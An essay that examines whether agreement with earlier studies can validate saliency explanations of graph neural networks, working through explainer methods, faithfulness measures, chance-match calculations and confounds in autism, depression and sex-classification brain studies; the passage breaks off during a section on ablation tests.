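# Can agreement with earlier findings validate saliency explanations of graph neural networks?

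## What a saliency map of a graph classifier claims, and what agreement can show

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies graphs, or the nodes inside them, by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Researchers train GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, sort people into groups by their brain scans and find patterns in gene networks. A trained GNN outputs a label but no reason for it, so researchers run an explainer, a method that gives each node, edge or feature a number for its influence on the prediction. These numbers are called attribution scores, and a picture of them is called a saliency map.

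Researchers often defend a saliency map by citing earlier work. In papers on autism classifiers, for example, they often argue that a map is trustworthy because it highlights brain regions that other studies have linked to autism. How much this argument proves depends on what a saliency map shows about a model and on how easily a wrong map could also have matched the earlier work.

### Graphs and message passing

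A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. In a brain network, the nodes are regions, and an edge usually joins two regions whose activity rises and falls together. Each node has a list of numbers called its features, such as a code for an atom's element. An adjacency matrix $A$ stores the edges. The entry $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 if none does. If the edges have weights, the entry for an edge is its weight instead of 1.

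Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break a layer of a GNN into three steps. The layer computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes, pools the messages that arrive at each node, and updates that node's numbers from the pooled message and its old numbers. This is message passing. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, write it in one line:

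$$h_u^{(\ell)} = \text{update}\Big(h_u^{(\ell-1)},\ \text{aggr}\big(\{h_v^{(\ell-1)} : v \in N(u)\}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_u^{(\ell)}$ is the list of numbers for node $u$ after layer $\ell$, which starts as the node's features, and $N(u)$ is the set of its neighbours. The function "aggr", such as a sum or a mean, ignores the order of the neighbours, and "update" contains weights that training adjusts.

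In a small example, three nodes in a row, A–B–C, have features 1, 0 and 0, and each layer adds to a node's number the numbers of its neighbours. The nodes hold 1, 1 and 0 after one layer, and 2, 2 and 1 after two. Node C's number now depends on A's feature, two edges away. In general, $k$ layers let a node draw on everything within $k$ edges. To classify a whole graph, the network combines the numbers of all the nodes into one list, for instance by averaging, and an ordinary classifier turns that list into a probability for each class.

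The mixing makes GNNs hard to explain. By the last layer, the value at C depends partly on A, so a high score for C at that layer doesn't necessarily mean that anything about C itself mattered.

### Fixed, computed and learned edges

Chemical bonds exist before a model is trained, whereas brain researchers have to compute the edges of their graphs from data. Kim and Ye (2020), in *Understanding Graph Isomorphism Network for rs-fMRI Functional Connectivity Analysis*, trained a GNN to classify people as male or female from brain scans taken at rest. They correlated the activity of every pair of 400 brain regions and kept the strongest 30% of the correlations as edges. These edges differ from person to person but do not change during training.

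Other models have learned graph structure: edges or edge weights that the model estimates or reweights while it trains. A graph attention network computes a weight $\alpha_{uv}$ for each neighbour from the current numbers of the two nodes and then takes a weighted sum,

$$h_u' = \sum_{v \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \alpha_{uv}\, W h_v,$$

where $W$ is a matrix of trained weights and the $\alpha_{uv}$ add up to 1 for each node $u$. *BrainNNExplainer* (2021) takes another route. It learns a single edge mask for all subjects, multiplies each subject's connection strengths by that mask, and trains the classifier again on the masked networks.

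A large learned weight does not necessarily mean that an edge is important to a prediction. The weight sets how much of a neighbour's message enters the sum, but later layers can amplify that message or cancel it. Ying and colleagues also object that an edge's attention value is the same whichever node's label one wants to explain, although an edge can be essential for one node and irrelevant to another. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language models, object more broadly that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any other explanation.

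### How explainers compute their scores

The simplest explainer takes the gradient. Let $y^c$ be the model's score for class $c$ and $X_n$ the features of node $n$. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues, in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, who carried several explainers over from image networks to graphs, score the node by

$$L^c[n] = \big\lVert \text{ReLU}\big(\partial y^c / \partial X_n\big)\big\rVert ,$$

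where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the norm collapses the list of derivatives into one number. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and that can mislead. Suppose the output rises in step with a feature until the feature reaches 1 and then stays flat at 1. For an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though this feature produced the whole output.

Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, repair this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

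$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the flat-topped example has gradient 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the rest, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, exactly what the feature added to the output. In general, the scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. However, the method requires choosing a baseline to represent "nothing". A black image is a natural choice for a photograph, but the choice is much less obvious for an atom or a brain region.

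Grad-CAM works on a hidden layer. Write $F_{k,n}$ for the value of hidden feature $k$ at node $n$, in a graph with $N$ nodes. The method first averages the gradient of the class score over all nodes to get a weight for each hidden feature, and then scores each node by its weighted features:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_{k,n}}, \qquad L^c[n] = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c F_{k,n}\Big)$$

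GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, runs a small optimisation for each prediction. It freezes the trained model $\Phi$, attaches an adjustable number to every edge, and looks for the mask $M$ that keeps the predicted label $\hat y$ as probable as possible:

$$\min_M\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = \hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each mask value to between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies the matching edge by the result. Penalties keep the mask small and push its values toward 0 or 1, and a threshold then removes the weak edges. This mask is not learned graph structure, since the model stays frozen, but the mask in *BrainNNExplainer* becomes learned structure when the classifier trains on it again.

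### From scores to a list of regions

Kim and Ye's study shows how many choices lie between a trained network and a finding. They had scans of 942 people, 531 of them female. Each region's only feature was a code identifying that region, so people's graphs differed only in their edges. The network classified 84.6% of people correctly. For each test subject, Kim and Ye computed a Grad-CAM map at the input layer, which reduces to a sum of plain gradients with features of this kind. They averaged the maps over subjects, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and kept the top 5% of regions for each sex (20 of the 400), a cutoff they concede was heuristic.

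Of the 20 regions for the female class, 30% belong to the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest, as do 35% of those for the male class. An earlier study had also found 35% of its top features there, seven out of 20. Other earlier work had reported stronger connectivity in the left hemisphere for women and in the right for men. Consistent with this, 65% of the regions for the female class are in the left hemisphere, and 55% of those for the male class are in the right. Kim and Ye write that the findings on the default mode network "suggest the validity of our saliency mapping method", and they count the hemisphere results as further support.

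They also ran a rival method, a different GNN with a different explainer, on the same scans. Its map also showed the default mode network prominently, so both maps pass the test of agreement with earlier findings. Yet by the coordinates in the published lists, the two maps share only 7 of 20 regions for the female class and 1 of 20 for the male. Two random draws of 20 regions from 400 would share one on average. Each map could still be right about its own GNN, since the GNNs differ. But agreement that "the default mode network matters" cannot distinguish between the two maps.

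### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that papers on explanation often conflate. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction. *BAGEL* (Rathee, Anand and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark for GNNs that tests the two properties separately.

To measure plausibility, researchers need a reference explanation, a set of nodes or edges that they treat as correct. Many papers call it the "ground truth". In synthetic data, it is a pattern that the researchers planted in some of the graphs. One of Rathee and colleagues' datasets represents film reviews as graphs of words, and the reference explanation is the words that human readers marked as their reasons for judging a review positive or negative.

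The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen node inside the reference explanation scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside it, so 1 is perfect and random scores would give 0.5. F1 is computed from a list of nodes instead of scores. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of listed nodes that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference nodes that are listed). The choice of measure can change how explainers rank. On the film reviews, with one type of GNN, Rathee and colleagues give Grad-CAM the best score of all explainers on a ranking measure related to AUROC, 0.67, but the worst F1, 0.34, after thresholding its scores at their mean.

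Scores can also vary widely with the dataset. In *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026), integrated gradients applied to the same GNN architecture reach an AUROC of 0.88 on one synthetic dataset and 0.22 on another. The second score is well below chance, so the explainer mostly ranked the planted pattern below everything else. Either the explainer misdescribed that network or the network did not use the pattern as expected, and the AUROC cannot distinguish these cases. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) treats planted patterns as only reasonable approximations of the right answer, since nobody knows whether the GNN predicts in the way its makers expect.

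In brain studies, researchers mostly have no reference explanation, and they assess plausibility through a narrative comparison like Kim and Ye's. They go through the list of regions and cite papers that mention the same ones. This test has no score and no fixed rule for what counts as a miss.

### Faithfulness

A faithful explanation has to pass two tests. It is sufficient if the highlighted part alone preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing that part changes the prediction. The usual scores are Fid− for sufficiency and Fid+ for necessity. For $N$ graphs $G_i$ with highlighted parts $S_i$,

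$$\text{Fid}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(S_i)\big], \qquad \text{Fid}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(G_i) - f(G_i \setminus S_i)\big],$$

where $f$ is the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted for the full graph. Suppose a model is 90% confident on a whole brain network, 85% confident when it receives only the 20 highlighted regions, and 40% confident when it receives everything except those regions. Then Fid− is 0.05 and Fid+ is 0.50. A low Fid− and a high Fid+ are good. Rathee and colleagues use the same two differences under the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

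These formulas compare the model with itself, without using expert opinion or a reference explanation. *Zorro* (2021) points out that "explaining" a prediction by the entire input gives the maximum Fid+. Careful comparisons therefore hold the size of the explanation constant, as *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) does. The scores also have deeper faults. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) shows that Fid+ can go up as an explanation gets worse.

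Still, even a crude faithfulness test can catch problems that a reader would miss by looking at the explanations. The 2020 survey compared explainers with random scores on a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood-brain barrier, counting 30% of each molecule as important. Random scores had a Fid+ of 0.12, compared with 0.11 for GNNExplainer and 0.45 for a method called SubgraphX. The survey also shows two of the highlighted patterns from this dataset and describes their chemical meaning as unclear, so looking at them would not have settled which explainer to believe.

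Plausibility and faithfulness can favour different methods on the same graphs. Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested twelve explainers on eight GNN architectures. For classifying whole graphs, the most plausible combination of explainer and architecture used plain gradients on edges, while the most faithful used integrated gradients on edges. When they averaged over architectures, however, one explainer, SubgraphX, did best on both measures. The graph isomorphism network, which Kim and Ye used for their brain maps, was the hardest architecture to explain on both measures. Longa and colleagues worked with synthetic graphs, so this result is a reason to test such maps but doesn't prove that they are wrong.

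### Two links, one piece of evidence

When a paper concludes from a saliency map that certain regions are involved in a condition, the conclusion depends on two links. The map-to-model link is that the model used the highlighted regions. The model-to-world link is that what the model used reflects the real phenomenon rather than a quirk of the data. Authors offer agreement with the literature as support for both links at once.

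Agreement tests neither link directly. On the map-to-model link, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that prior knowledge is independent of the model, whose real mechanism may be implausible. It illustrates the opposite failure with a filter that traces outlines in a photograph, producing what look like sensible explanations of an image classifier without using the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg add that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also note that a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong, so a test that rewards sensible-looking explanations penalises faithful ones when the model errs.

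A saliency map can faithfully show what a classifier relies on even when the classifier does not rely on effects of the disease. For example, a classifier might separate patients from volunteers by how much they moved their heads in the scanner. Head motion would then be a confound, a variable linked to both the input and the label. A faithful map would highlight the regions whose signals motion disturbs. If earlier studies failed to correct for motion, they would have reported those regions too, and the map would match their findings because of head motion rather than the disease.

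There is still a respectable case for plausibility. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, keeps it among the standard requirements for explanations because people more readily accept and interpret explanations that fit what they know. Rathee and colleagues instead use it to check whether the GNN itself gets the right answer for the right reasons. Agreement does bear on this model-to-world link, provided that the explainer has identified the model's reasons correctly. Without that condition, a low score is ambiguous. Rathee and colleagues acknowledge that the fault may lie with the model or with the explainer, and that it is impossible to disentangle the two. A high score is ambiguous in the same way, though authors have less reason to worry about it.

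So it would be sensible to test faithfulness first and compare with the literature afterwards. Many papers go straight to the comparison, which is understandable because outside synthetic data there is rarely a known correct explanation to check against. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) gives this as the reason faithfulness is much harder to establish than plausibility.

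### How far agreement should move belief

An indirect test can still be evidence. Bayes' rule says how much. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the explanation is right, with both links intact, and let $A$ be the observation that it agrees with earlier findings. Then

$$P(H \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(A \mid H)\,P(H) + P(A \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}.$$

Suppose an explanation is as likely to be right as wrong, and a right one would agree with the literature 90% of the time. If a wrong one would agree 60% of the time, agreement raises the probability that the explanation is right from 50% to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. If a wrong one would agree only 10% of the time, agreement raises it to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Papers argue at length that a good map would match earlier findings, but these invented figures show that the result depends heavily on how often a bad map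 would match them too.

| Chance that a wrong explanation agrees | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the right-hand column, where wrong explanations agree 60% of the time, agreement raises belief by ten points and disagreement lowers it by thirty. An easy test is more informative when a map fails it, so the comparison is worth running even where passing means little, but only if failure counts against the map. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states this condition for explanations of language models, saying that a check has to be able to refute the explanation. Kim and Ye's map also highlighted regions for movement and vision, where by their own account the earlier evidence for sex differences is less established. They took these regions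 as additional evidence for such differences and as a sign of their method's sensitivity. If a strong match validates the method and a weak match counts as a discovery, every map passes. Right and wrong maps are then equally likely to pass, so passing should not change belief.

The hemisphere comparison allows a rough estimate of how often a wrong map would match earlier findings. The male list counted as leaning right with 11 regions against 9, the smallest majority that 20 regions permit. If half of all regions lie on each side, a random list of 20 has a majority on a given side about 41% of the time, and two random lists would lean left for women and right for men about 17% of the time. That would be a fairly demanding test if it were the only comparison and had been chosen in advance. But a brain map can also be compared with large literatures on networks and on single regions. An author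 who could make five independent comparisons of this difficulty, and report whichever one fitted, would find a match for a random map about 60% of the time.

Even a comparison with random lists assumes that a wrong map is random, which probably overstates what agreement shows. An explainer may favour nodes with many connections whatever the model has learned, and earlier studies may often have named well-connected regions for unrelated reasons. The classifier and the earlier studies may also share a confound. In either case, a wrong map would agree with the literature more often than a random list would, and the comparison would not reveal this.

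## Autism and depression classifiers built on brain connectivity

Researchers have compared brain classifiers' saliency maps with earlier studies in much the same way since 2018. Some recent papers, however, report enough about their models to show how little this comparison can establish, and in at least one, researchers ran stronger tests before making the comparison.

### Sex classification in UK Biobank

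Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2018), in *Graph Saliency Maps through Spectral Convolutional Networks*, trained a GNN to tell women from men using resting brain scans of 5,430 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each person's graph had 55 brain regions. The network classified 88.06% of held-out people correctly over ten runs with different random seeds.

Arslan and colleagues scored the regions with class activation mapping, an older relative of Grad-CAM. To classify a person, the network averages each last-layer feature $f_i$ over all nodes and adds up the averages with class weights $w_i^c$. Class activation mapping applies the same weights at each node $v$ before the averaging:

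$$M_c(v) = \sum_i w_i^c f_i(v)$$

A region's score is therefore its contribution to the class score. But by the time this contribution is calculated, message passing has already mixed information from different regions. Each of the five layers can draw on nodes up to nine edges away, so in a graph of 55 regions the value at one region can depend on all the others.

The same four regions, all in the default mode network, ranked highest in almost every person and every repetition. Arslan and colleagues cited a study that had found stronger connectivity in this network in women, and wrote that such evidence "further validated the neurobiological relevance" of the regions.

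The stability across repetitions is good evidence that the map was not an accident of one training run. The agreement with the earlier study adds less, because that study also used UK Biobank data, from 5,216 participants, and the two samples probably overlap heavily. If women and men in UK Biobank differ in how much they move in the scanner, that difference could affect the same regions in both analyses. The earlier study also found stronger connectivity in men's visual and sensorimotor regions. None of the map's top four regions is among these, but Arslan and colleagues did not count this against the map.

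Four matching regions in one network are also weaker evidence than four independent matches. The 55 regions fall into networks because of their strong connections to one another, and message passing makes the values of connected nodes more similar. If one default mode region scores high, its neighbours will tend to score high too.

### The same argument in autism and depression

Most autism classifiers use ABIDE, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange, which pools scans from many research sites. In *Brain Network Classification Based on Graph Contrastive Learning and Graph Transformer*, Yao and Zhu (2025) trained a graph transformer on data from 871 ABIDE participants. A graph transformer is a GNN in which any node can attend to any other, whether or not an edge joins them. Their model reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that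 takes the connection strengths as a flat list.

Yao and Zhu ranked brain regions by attention score. The top three were the left middle temporal gyrus, the left angular gyrus and the left middle occipital gyrus. They linked these three and two frontal regions to autism, and concluded that the results "validate" the model's ability to find disease-relevant regions.

The citations provide weak support. For the angular gyrus, Yao and Zhu cite a general review of the region's functions and a commission report on the future of autism care. For the middle temporal gyrus, on the outer surface of the temporal lobe, they cite a 1994 review of the *medial* temporal lobe, which is on the inner side and includes the hippocampus. Their reference list does contain a paper on the middle temporal gyrus in autism, but they cite it for the superior frontal gyrus, so the citation numbers may have been mixed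 up. They cite nothing for the occipital region. Such mistakes are easy to make, and they are easy to miss when a comparison has no score, because the text reads the same whether or not the citations fit. Yao and Zhu tested the parts of their model by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the regions this way.

*GAT-LI* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) checked more carefully whether its saliency maps reflected the model. The study trained a graph attention network on 1,035 ABIDE participants (68.0% accuracy, against 66.2% for an SVM) and compared three explainers by setting the highest-scoring features to zero. GNNExplainer did best. Zeroing its top 605 features, 5% of the total, lowered accuracy to 64.7%, and zeroing the top 2,115 lowered it to 56.0%. These results support the ranking as a whole but provide little evidence about the ten connections the paper then discusses, which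 are a tiny part of the top 605 features.

Only three of the ten connections differed between the autistic and control groups at the usual 5% level, and none of the three would survive a standard correction for ten tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that the sample was too small. A GNN may also use a connection only in combination with others, so this doesn't prove that the list is wrong. Hu and colleagues still found earlier support for the regions involved, including lower activation of one region during learning, reduced activity of another in a working-memory task, and changes over time in the thickness of a third, but none of these is a measure of connectivity at rest.

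Cui, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Connectome-Based Brain Disorder Analysis*, make similar matches for HIV, bipolar disorder and Parkinson's disease. For HIV, they support one region with a finding of lower grey matter volume. The HIV dataset had 70 people. In ten-fold cross-validation, which tests on a tenth of the data at a time, each test group has seven people, so classifying one more person correctly raises the group's accuracy by 14 percentage points.

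In a September 2026 study, *Universum Inspired Graph Contrast Learning for Major Depressive Disorder Identification*, Qin, Hong and colleagues trained a GNN at one Chinese hospital site and adapted it to two others. They used a version of Grad-CAM, a method that has failed controlled tests on brain scans, and matched the top 14 of 90 regions to the depression literature. The model recognised only 29% of the patients at one of the new sites, but the procedure gave a similar map there, so the procedure can evidently produce a plausible map even when the model performs poorly.

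Qin and colleagues also removed each of the 14 regions in turn and retrained the model. Accuracy at the other new site fell from 67% to between 61% and 66%, and to 60% when they removed all 14 together. They call this "definitive evidence" that the regions drive the predictions. However, these accuracies had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points across test runs, and the paper doesn't report what happens when low-scoring regions are removed. Removing any region might have lowered accuracy by a few points. Retraining also tests what a new model can do without a region, so it doesn't show which regions the original model used.

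The paper lists as one of the method's advantages constraints to "ensure that the identified important regions align with established neurobiological knowledge". If the method did ensure this, the alignment could not be evidence that the saliency map is correct. Elsewhere, the paper more modestly calls the regional analysis descriptive and exploratory.

### A plausible map that its authors decline to trust

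Madani, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Anatomy*, had a map at least as presentable as these. In their autism classifier, the posterior cingulate cortex scored 14.2% and the precuneus 11.8%. These two neighbouring regions near the back of the brain belong to the default mode network, which earlier studies have linked to autism. If the percentages are shares of a total over all 116 regions, the pair holds 26% of it, compared with 1.7% if every region had an equal share. (Madani and colleagues acknowledge that the scaling is not fully specified.)

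The paper reports two sets of results, both from the first release of ABIDE.

| Data | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people, 60 of them for testing | Graph convolutional network, 116 regions (source of the map) | 73.3% |
| | Graph convolutional network, 39 regions | 84.0% |
| | Ensemble of five graph attention networks | 95.0% |
| 1,035 people, five-fold cross-validation | Support vector machine | 69.37% |
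| | Logistic regression | 68.89% |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 68.79% |
| | BrainGAT, a graph attention model | 58.26% |

The map comes from the weakest of the three models in the smaller dataset, a model that misclassified 16 of 60 people. The 95.0% comes from the ensemble, which has a different architecture and, according to the list of configurations, divides the brain differently, into 39 regions. Nobody has shown what the ensemble relied on.

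The 95.0% is also less certain than it looks. It corresponds to 57 correct answers out of 60, and one more mistake would have made it 93.3%. Madani and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 98.3%, which generously assumes that nobody chose the model by its test results. The same formula gives roughly 61% to 83% for the network the map came from. The 84.0% cannot be a score out of 60, since 50 correct answers make 83.3% and 51 make 85.0%. The 60 test subjects came from the same scanning sites as the training subjects, so the result does not show that the ensemble would work at a new hospital.

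In the larger dataset, the graph model came last, 11 points behind the SVM and only 7 points above labeling everyone a control. The preprocessing, regions and architecture all differed from the ensemble's, so this doesn't refute the ensemble. The correction for site differences also used the diagnosis, which may have leaked label information into the test data. Still, these results give no reason to think that GNNs generally classify these scans better than simpler models do.

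Madani and colleagues list three controls that would have helped but are missing from the results. Retraining with other random seeds would show whether the same regions rank highest each time. Shuffling the labels would show whether those regions still rank highest when there is nothing to learn. Measuring how well the gradient scores agree with GNNExplainer, which they applied to the same network, would show how much the map depends on the explainer.

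Without these controls, they do not take the plausible regions as evidence that site, head motion, age or sex played no part. In their view, attribution describes what the classifier relied on, and a region's name does not explain why its signals differed between the groups. This seems right, because the map contains only brain regions. If a classifier has learned to recognise a scanner, its map will still highlight brain regions, some of which will already be in the autism literature.

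The available records could not settle the matter either, because they lack the number of patients at each site, the ages in each group and a summary of head motion. The preprocessing corrected for motion but, according to its description, excluded data only when the mean displacement exceeded 3 mm.

### How site and head motion produce plausible regions

Suppose that two sites each scan 100 people, and that 70 are patients at the first site and 30 at the second, so the whole sample is balanced. A classifier that detects only which scanner was used can still reach 70% accuracy by labelling everyone at the first site a patient and everyone at the second a control. On ABIDE, that would match the top of the 65–70% range that Madani and colleagues give for typical multi-site results. Splitting each site evenly between training and test data does not prevent this, because the shortcut works equally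 well in both. Testing on a site absent from the training data would reveal it. The classifier's saliency map would highlight whichever regions the two scanners record differently.

Head motion is harder to avoid, because it differs between the groups at almost every site. Pinheiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Autistic vs. Control Differences in MRI Scan Quality Across ABIDE-II Sites*, measured it in 1,277 people from the second release of ABIDE. The median displacement from one brain image to the next was 0.101 mm in autistic participants and 0.081 mm in controls, and autistic participants moved more at 12 of 14 sites. *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* reports a gap of about the same size in the first release, which Madani and colleagues used. A limit of 3 mm would not change such a gap. Stricter limits may leave a sample of autistic participants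 that no longer represents the group. When Pinheiro and colleagues simulated common quality rules, these excluded up to 31% of the autistic participants but 18% of the controls.

*Systematic evaluation of head motion on resting‐state functional connectivity MRI* measured where head motion affects connectivity maps in newborns. From 149 scans, the researchers selected the 37 with the least head motion and the 37 with the most. They then mapped which parts of the brain had activity correlated with that of the posterior cingulate cortex, which is also the top region in Madani and colleagues' map. Both groups showed the default mode network, but the pattern was blurred in the high-motion group, especially around the posterior cingulate itself. The groups did not differ in age, and dropping the images with the most movement reduced the blurring.

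According to *Tasked-Based Functional Brain Connectivity in Multisensory Control of Wrist Movement After Stroke*, Van Dijk and colleagues found that head motion is associated with weaker coupling between default mode and parietofrontal regions in young adults. Traces of motion around the posterior cingulate could therefore make that region appear both in a faithful saliency map and in the findings of earlier studies that corrected poorly for motion, in which case the match would not be evidence about autism.

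This mechanism could have produced Madani and colleagues' map, but the evidence doesn't show that it did. The newborn groups differed in motion by 0.27 mm, more than ten times the gap between autistic participants and controls, so the newborn study shows where motion has an effect but not how large that effect is in autism. Some autism findings also hold up when motion is properly tested. *Atypical functional connectome hierarchy in autism* repeated its group comparison with motion as a control variable, then with only the stillest half of the autistic participants and controls matched for motion. It also checked whether people with larger anomalies had moved more. None of the three analyses showed a noticeable effect of motion.

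A classifier study could run the same checks on its map. But *Brain motion networks predict head motion during rest- and task-fMRI* notes that most connectivity studies have not investigated whether motion explains their group differences. This also applies to the literature that researchers check new maps against.

### How many regions would match by chance

Even without a shared confound, some regions will match. Suppose that earlier papers implicate 60 of 116 regions in autism, and that a worthless map highlights ten regions at random. On average 10 × 60/116, or 5.2, of the ten will have support in the literature. The probability of eight or more matches is

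$$P(X \ge 8) = \sum_{k=8}^{10} \frac{\binom{60}{k}\binom{56}{10-k}}{\binom{116}{10}} \approx 0.06.$$

So eight matches out of ten would be fairly good evidence against a random map if the earlier literature covers 60 regions. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the number of regions covered, which none of the classifier papers discussed here reports.

| Regions implicated by earlier papers (of 116) | Average matches out of 10 | Chance of 8 or more |
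|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 5.2 | 6% |
| 80 | 6.9 | 35% |
| 100 | 8.6 | 86% |

The number of regions covered isn't fixed, because authors usually choose which papers to cite after they have seen the map. For example, studies of connectivity at rest, activity during tasks, and the thickness or volume of brain tissue might each implicate 60 regions, independently of one another. If an author decides in advance to count only connectivity studies, a random map still has a 6% chance of scoring eight or more. If the author accepts support of any kind, about 103 regions count, and the chance rises to about 92%. Hu and colleagues cite studies of both activity and thickness, and most authors who mix kinds of evidence this way probably don't think of it as a choice.

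Real maps are also less scattered than random draws. Qin and colleagues' 14 regions include five that appear on both sides of the brain, such as the hippocampus and the amygdala. A paper that implicates the left hippocampus will often be cited for the right one too. If ten regions come as five left–right pairs, and the literature implicates 30 of 58 pairs, the chance of eight or more matches rises from 6% to about 20%.

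Agreement on a short list of regions is even weaker evidence. Two regions chosen at random would both be among the 60 about 27% of the time, so a match for the top two regions in Madani and colleagues' map would be unremarkable even if the literature for comparison had been chosen beforehand.

### How sound the earlier findings are

There is reason to doubt that earlier findings on depression can serve as the right answers, which is how the literature has been used so far. In 2017 Müller and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 99 imaging experiments that compared brain activity in depressed and healthy people during emotional and cognitive tasks. The method, activation likelihood estimation, collects the coordinates at which each experiment found a difference and tests whether they cluster more tightly than expected by chance. According to *Parsing variability in borderline personality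 disorder*, neither the overall nor the subgroup analyses revealed a consistent pattern. Müller and colleagues suggested possible explanations, including uncorrected statistics, differences in experimental design and a mixed patient population.

A passage quoted in 1boringoldman's blog post *another possibility…* reports one exception, an analysis of emotional processing that converged on the left thalamus and part of the hippocampus. Five experiments contributed to this result.

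Later work is mixed. *The conscious processing of emotion in depression disorder* pooled studies of how depressed people recognise emotions. At a lenient threshold it found several regions, including the superior temporal gyrus, which appeared among both the areas with more activity and those with less. At a stricter threshold that corrects for multiple tests, it found none. *Meta-analysis of neural correlates of working memory, reward, and emotion processing*, which is more recent and uses another method, found stronger activity in depressed people in four regions, including the left putamen and the right inferior frontal gyrus. It would therefore be too strong to claim that no findings in depression imaging converge. These meta-analyses concern activity during tasks, so they bear on connectivity maps only where authors cite task studies in support.

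Findings about brain connectivity in autism are also inconsistent. *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism* analysed 1,402 ABIDE participants. In the first release, autistic people had lower connectivity across much of the brain. The second release showed few significant differences, and a separate group of 90 people in Utah showed none. The direction of the differences varied widely between individual sites. A saliency score usually has no direction, so researchers can cite studies that found either too much or too little connectivity in a region as support for the same map.

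Small samples are a likely cause. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) reach the conclusion in their title, *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* cites their result to help explain its own difficulty replicating an earlier finding, and adds that repeated resting-state scans often give inconsistent results. These studies relate brain measures to differences between individuals, so the required sample sizes may not apply to comparisons of patients with controls.

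Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, object that the problem is worst for studies that test one brain location at a time, and that models combining many regions can do better. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, suggest study design as another remedy. GNNs combine many regions, so Spisak and colleagues' objection favours them, but it also means that a classifier may be more replicable than the single-region findings researchers use to validate it.

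An unreliable literature makes agreement easier to obtain, because false positives from many small studies land in different places and spread across the brain over the years. In the earlier calculation, they raise the count from 60 regions towards 100, which makes agreement weaker evidence for a saliency map. Disagreement also becomes weaker evidence against a map, since earlier studies might not support one that correctly identified a new region.

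### Two datasets and region-by-region ablation

Gallo, El-Gazzar and colleagues (2023) used a stronger study design in *Functional connectivity signatures of major depressive disorder*. They drew on two large collections of resting-state scans: REST-meta-MDD, with 2,338 people from 25 Chinese cohorts, and PsyMRI, with 1,039 people from 23 cohorts around the world. For each person, they correlated the activity of 112 brain regions, kept the strongest half of the correlations as edges, and gave each node all of its correlations as features. They ran two kinds of explanation on each dataset separately and reported what appeared in both.

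The first was GCN-Explainer, their name for GNNExplainer. Four connections were among the ten most influential in both datasets:

- the left and right thalamus;
- the right lingual gyrus and right supracalcarine cortex, both visual areas;
- the left and right front parts of the supramarginal gyrus;
- the left and right medial frontal cortex.

Two random lists of ten from the 6,216 possible connections would share 0.016 connections on average, so the overlap is not due to chance. It could still be an effect of the method. Three of the four connections join a region to its counterpart on the other side of the brain, and Gallo and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect how they built the network's layers. Such a bias would appear in both datasets and look like a replication.

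In the second test, ablation, Gallo and colleagues deleted each region's list of correlations from the test data in turn and measured the loss of accuracy, with ten repetitions per region. This test does not rely on a learned mask. Two regions stood out in both datasets.

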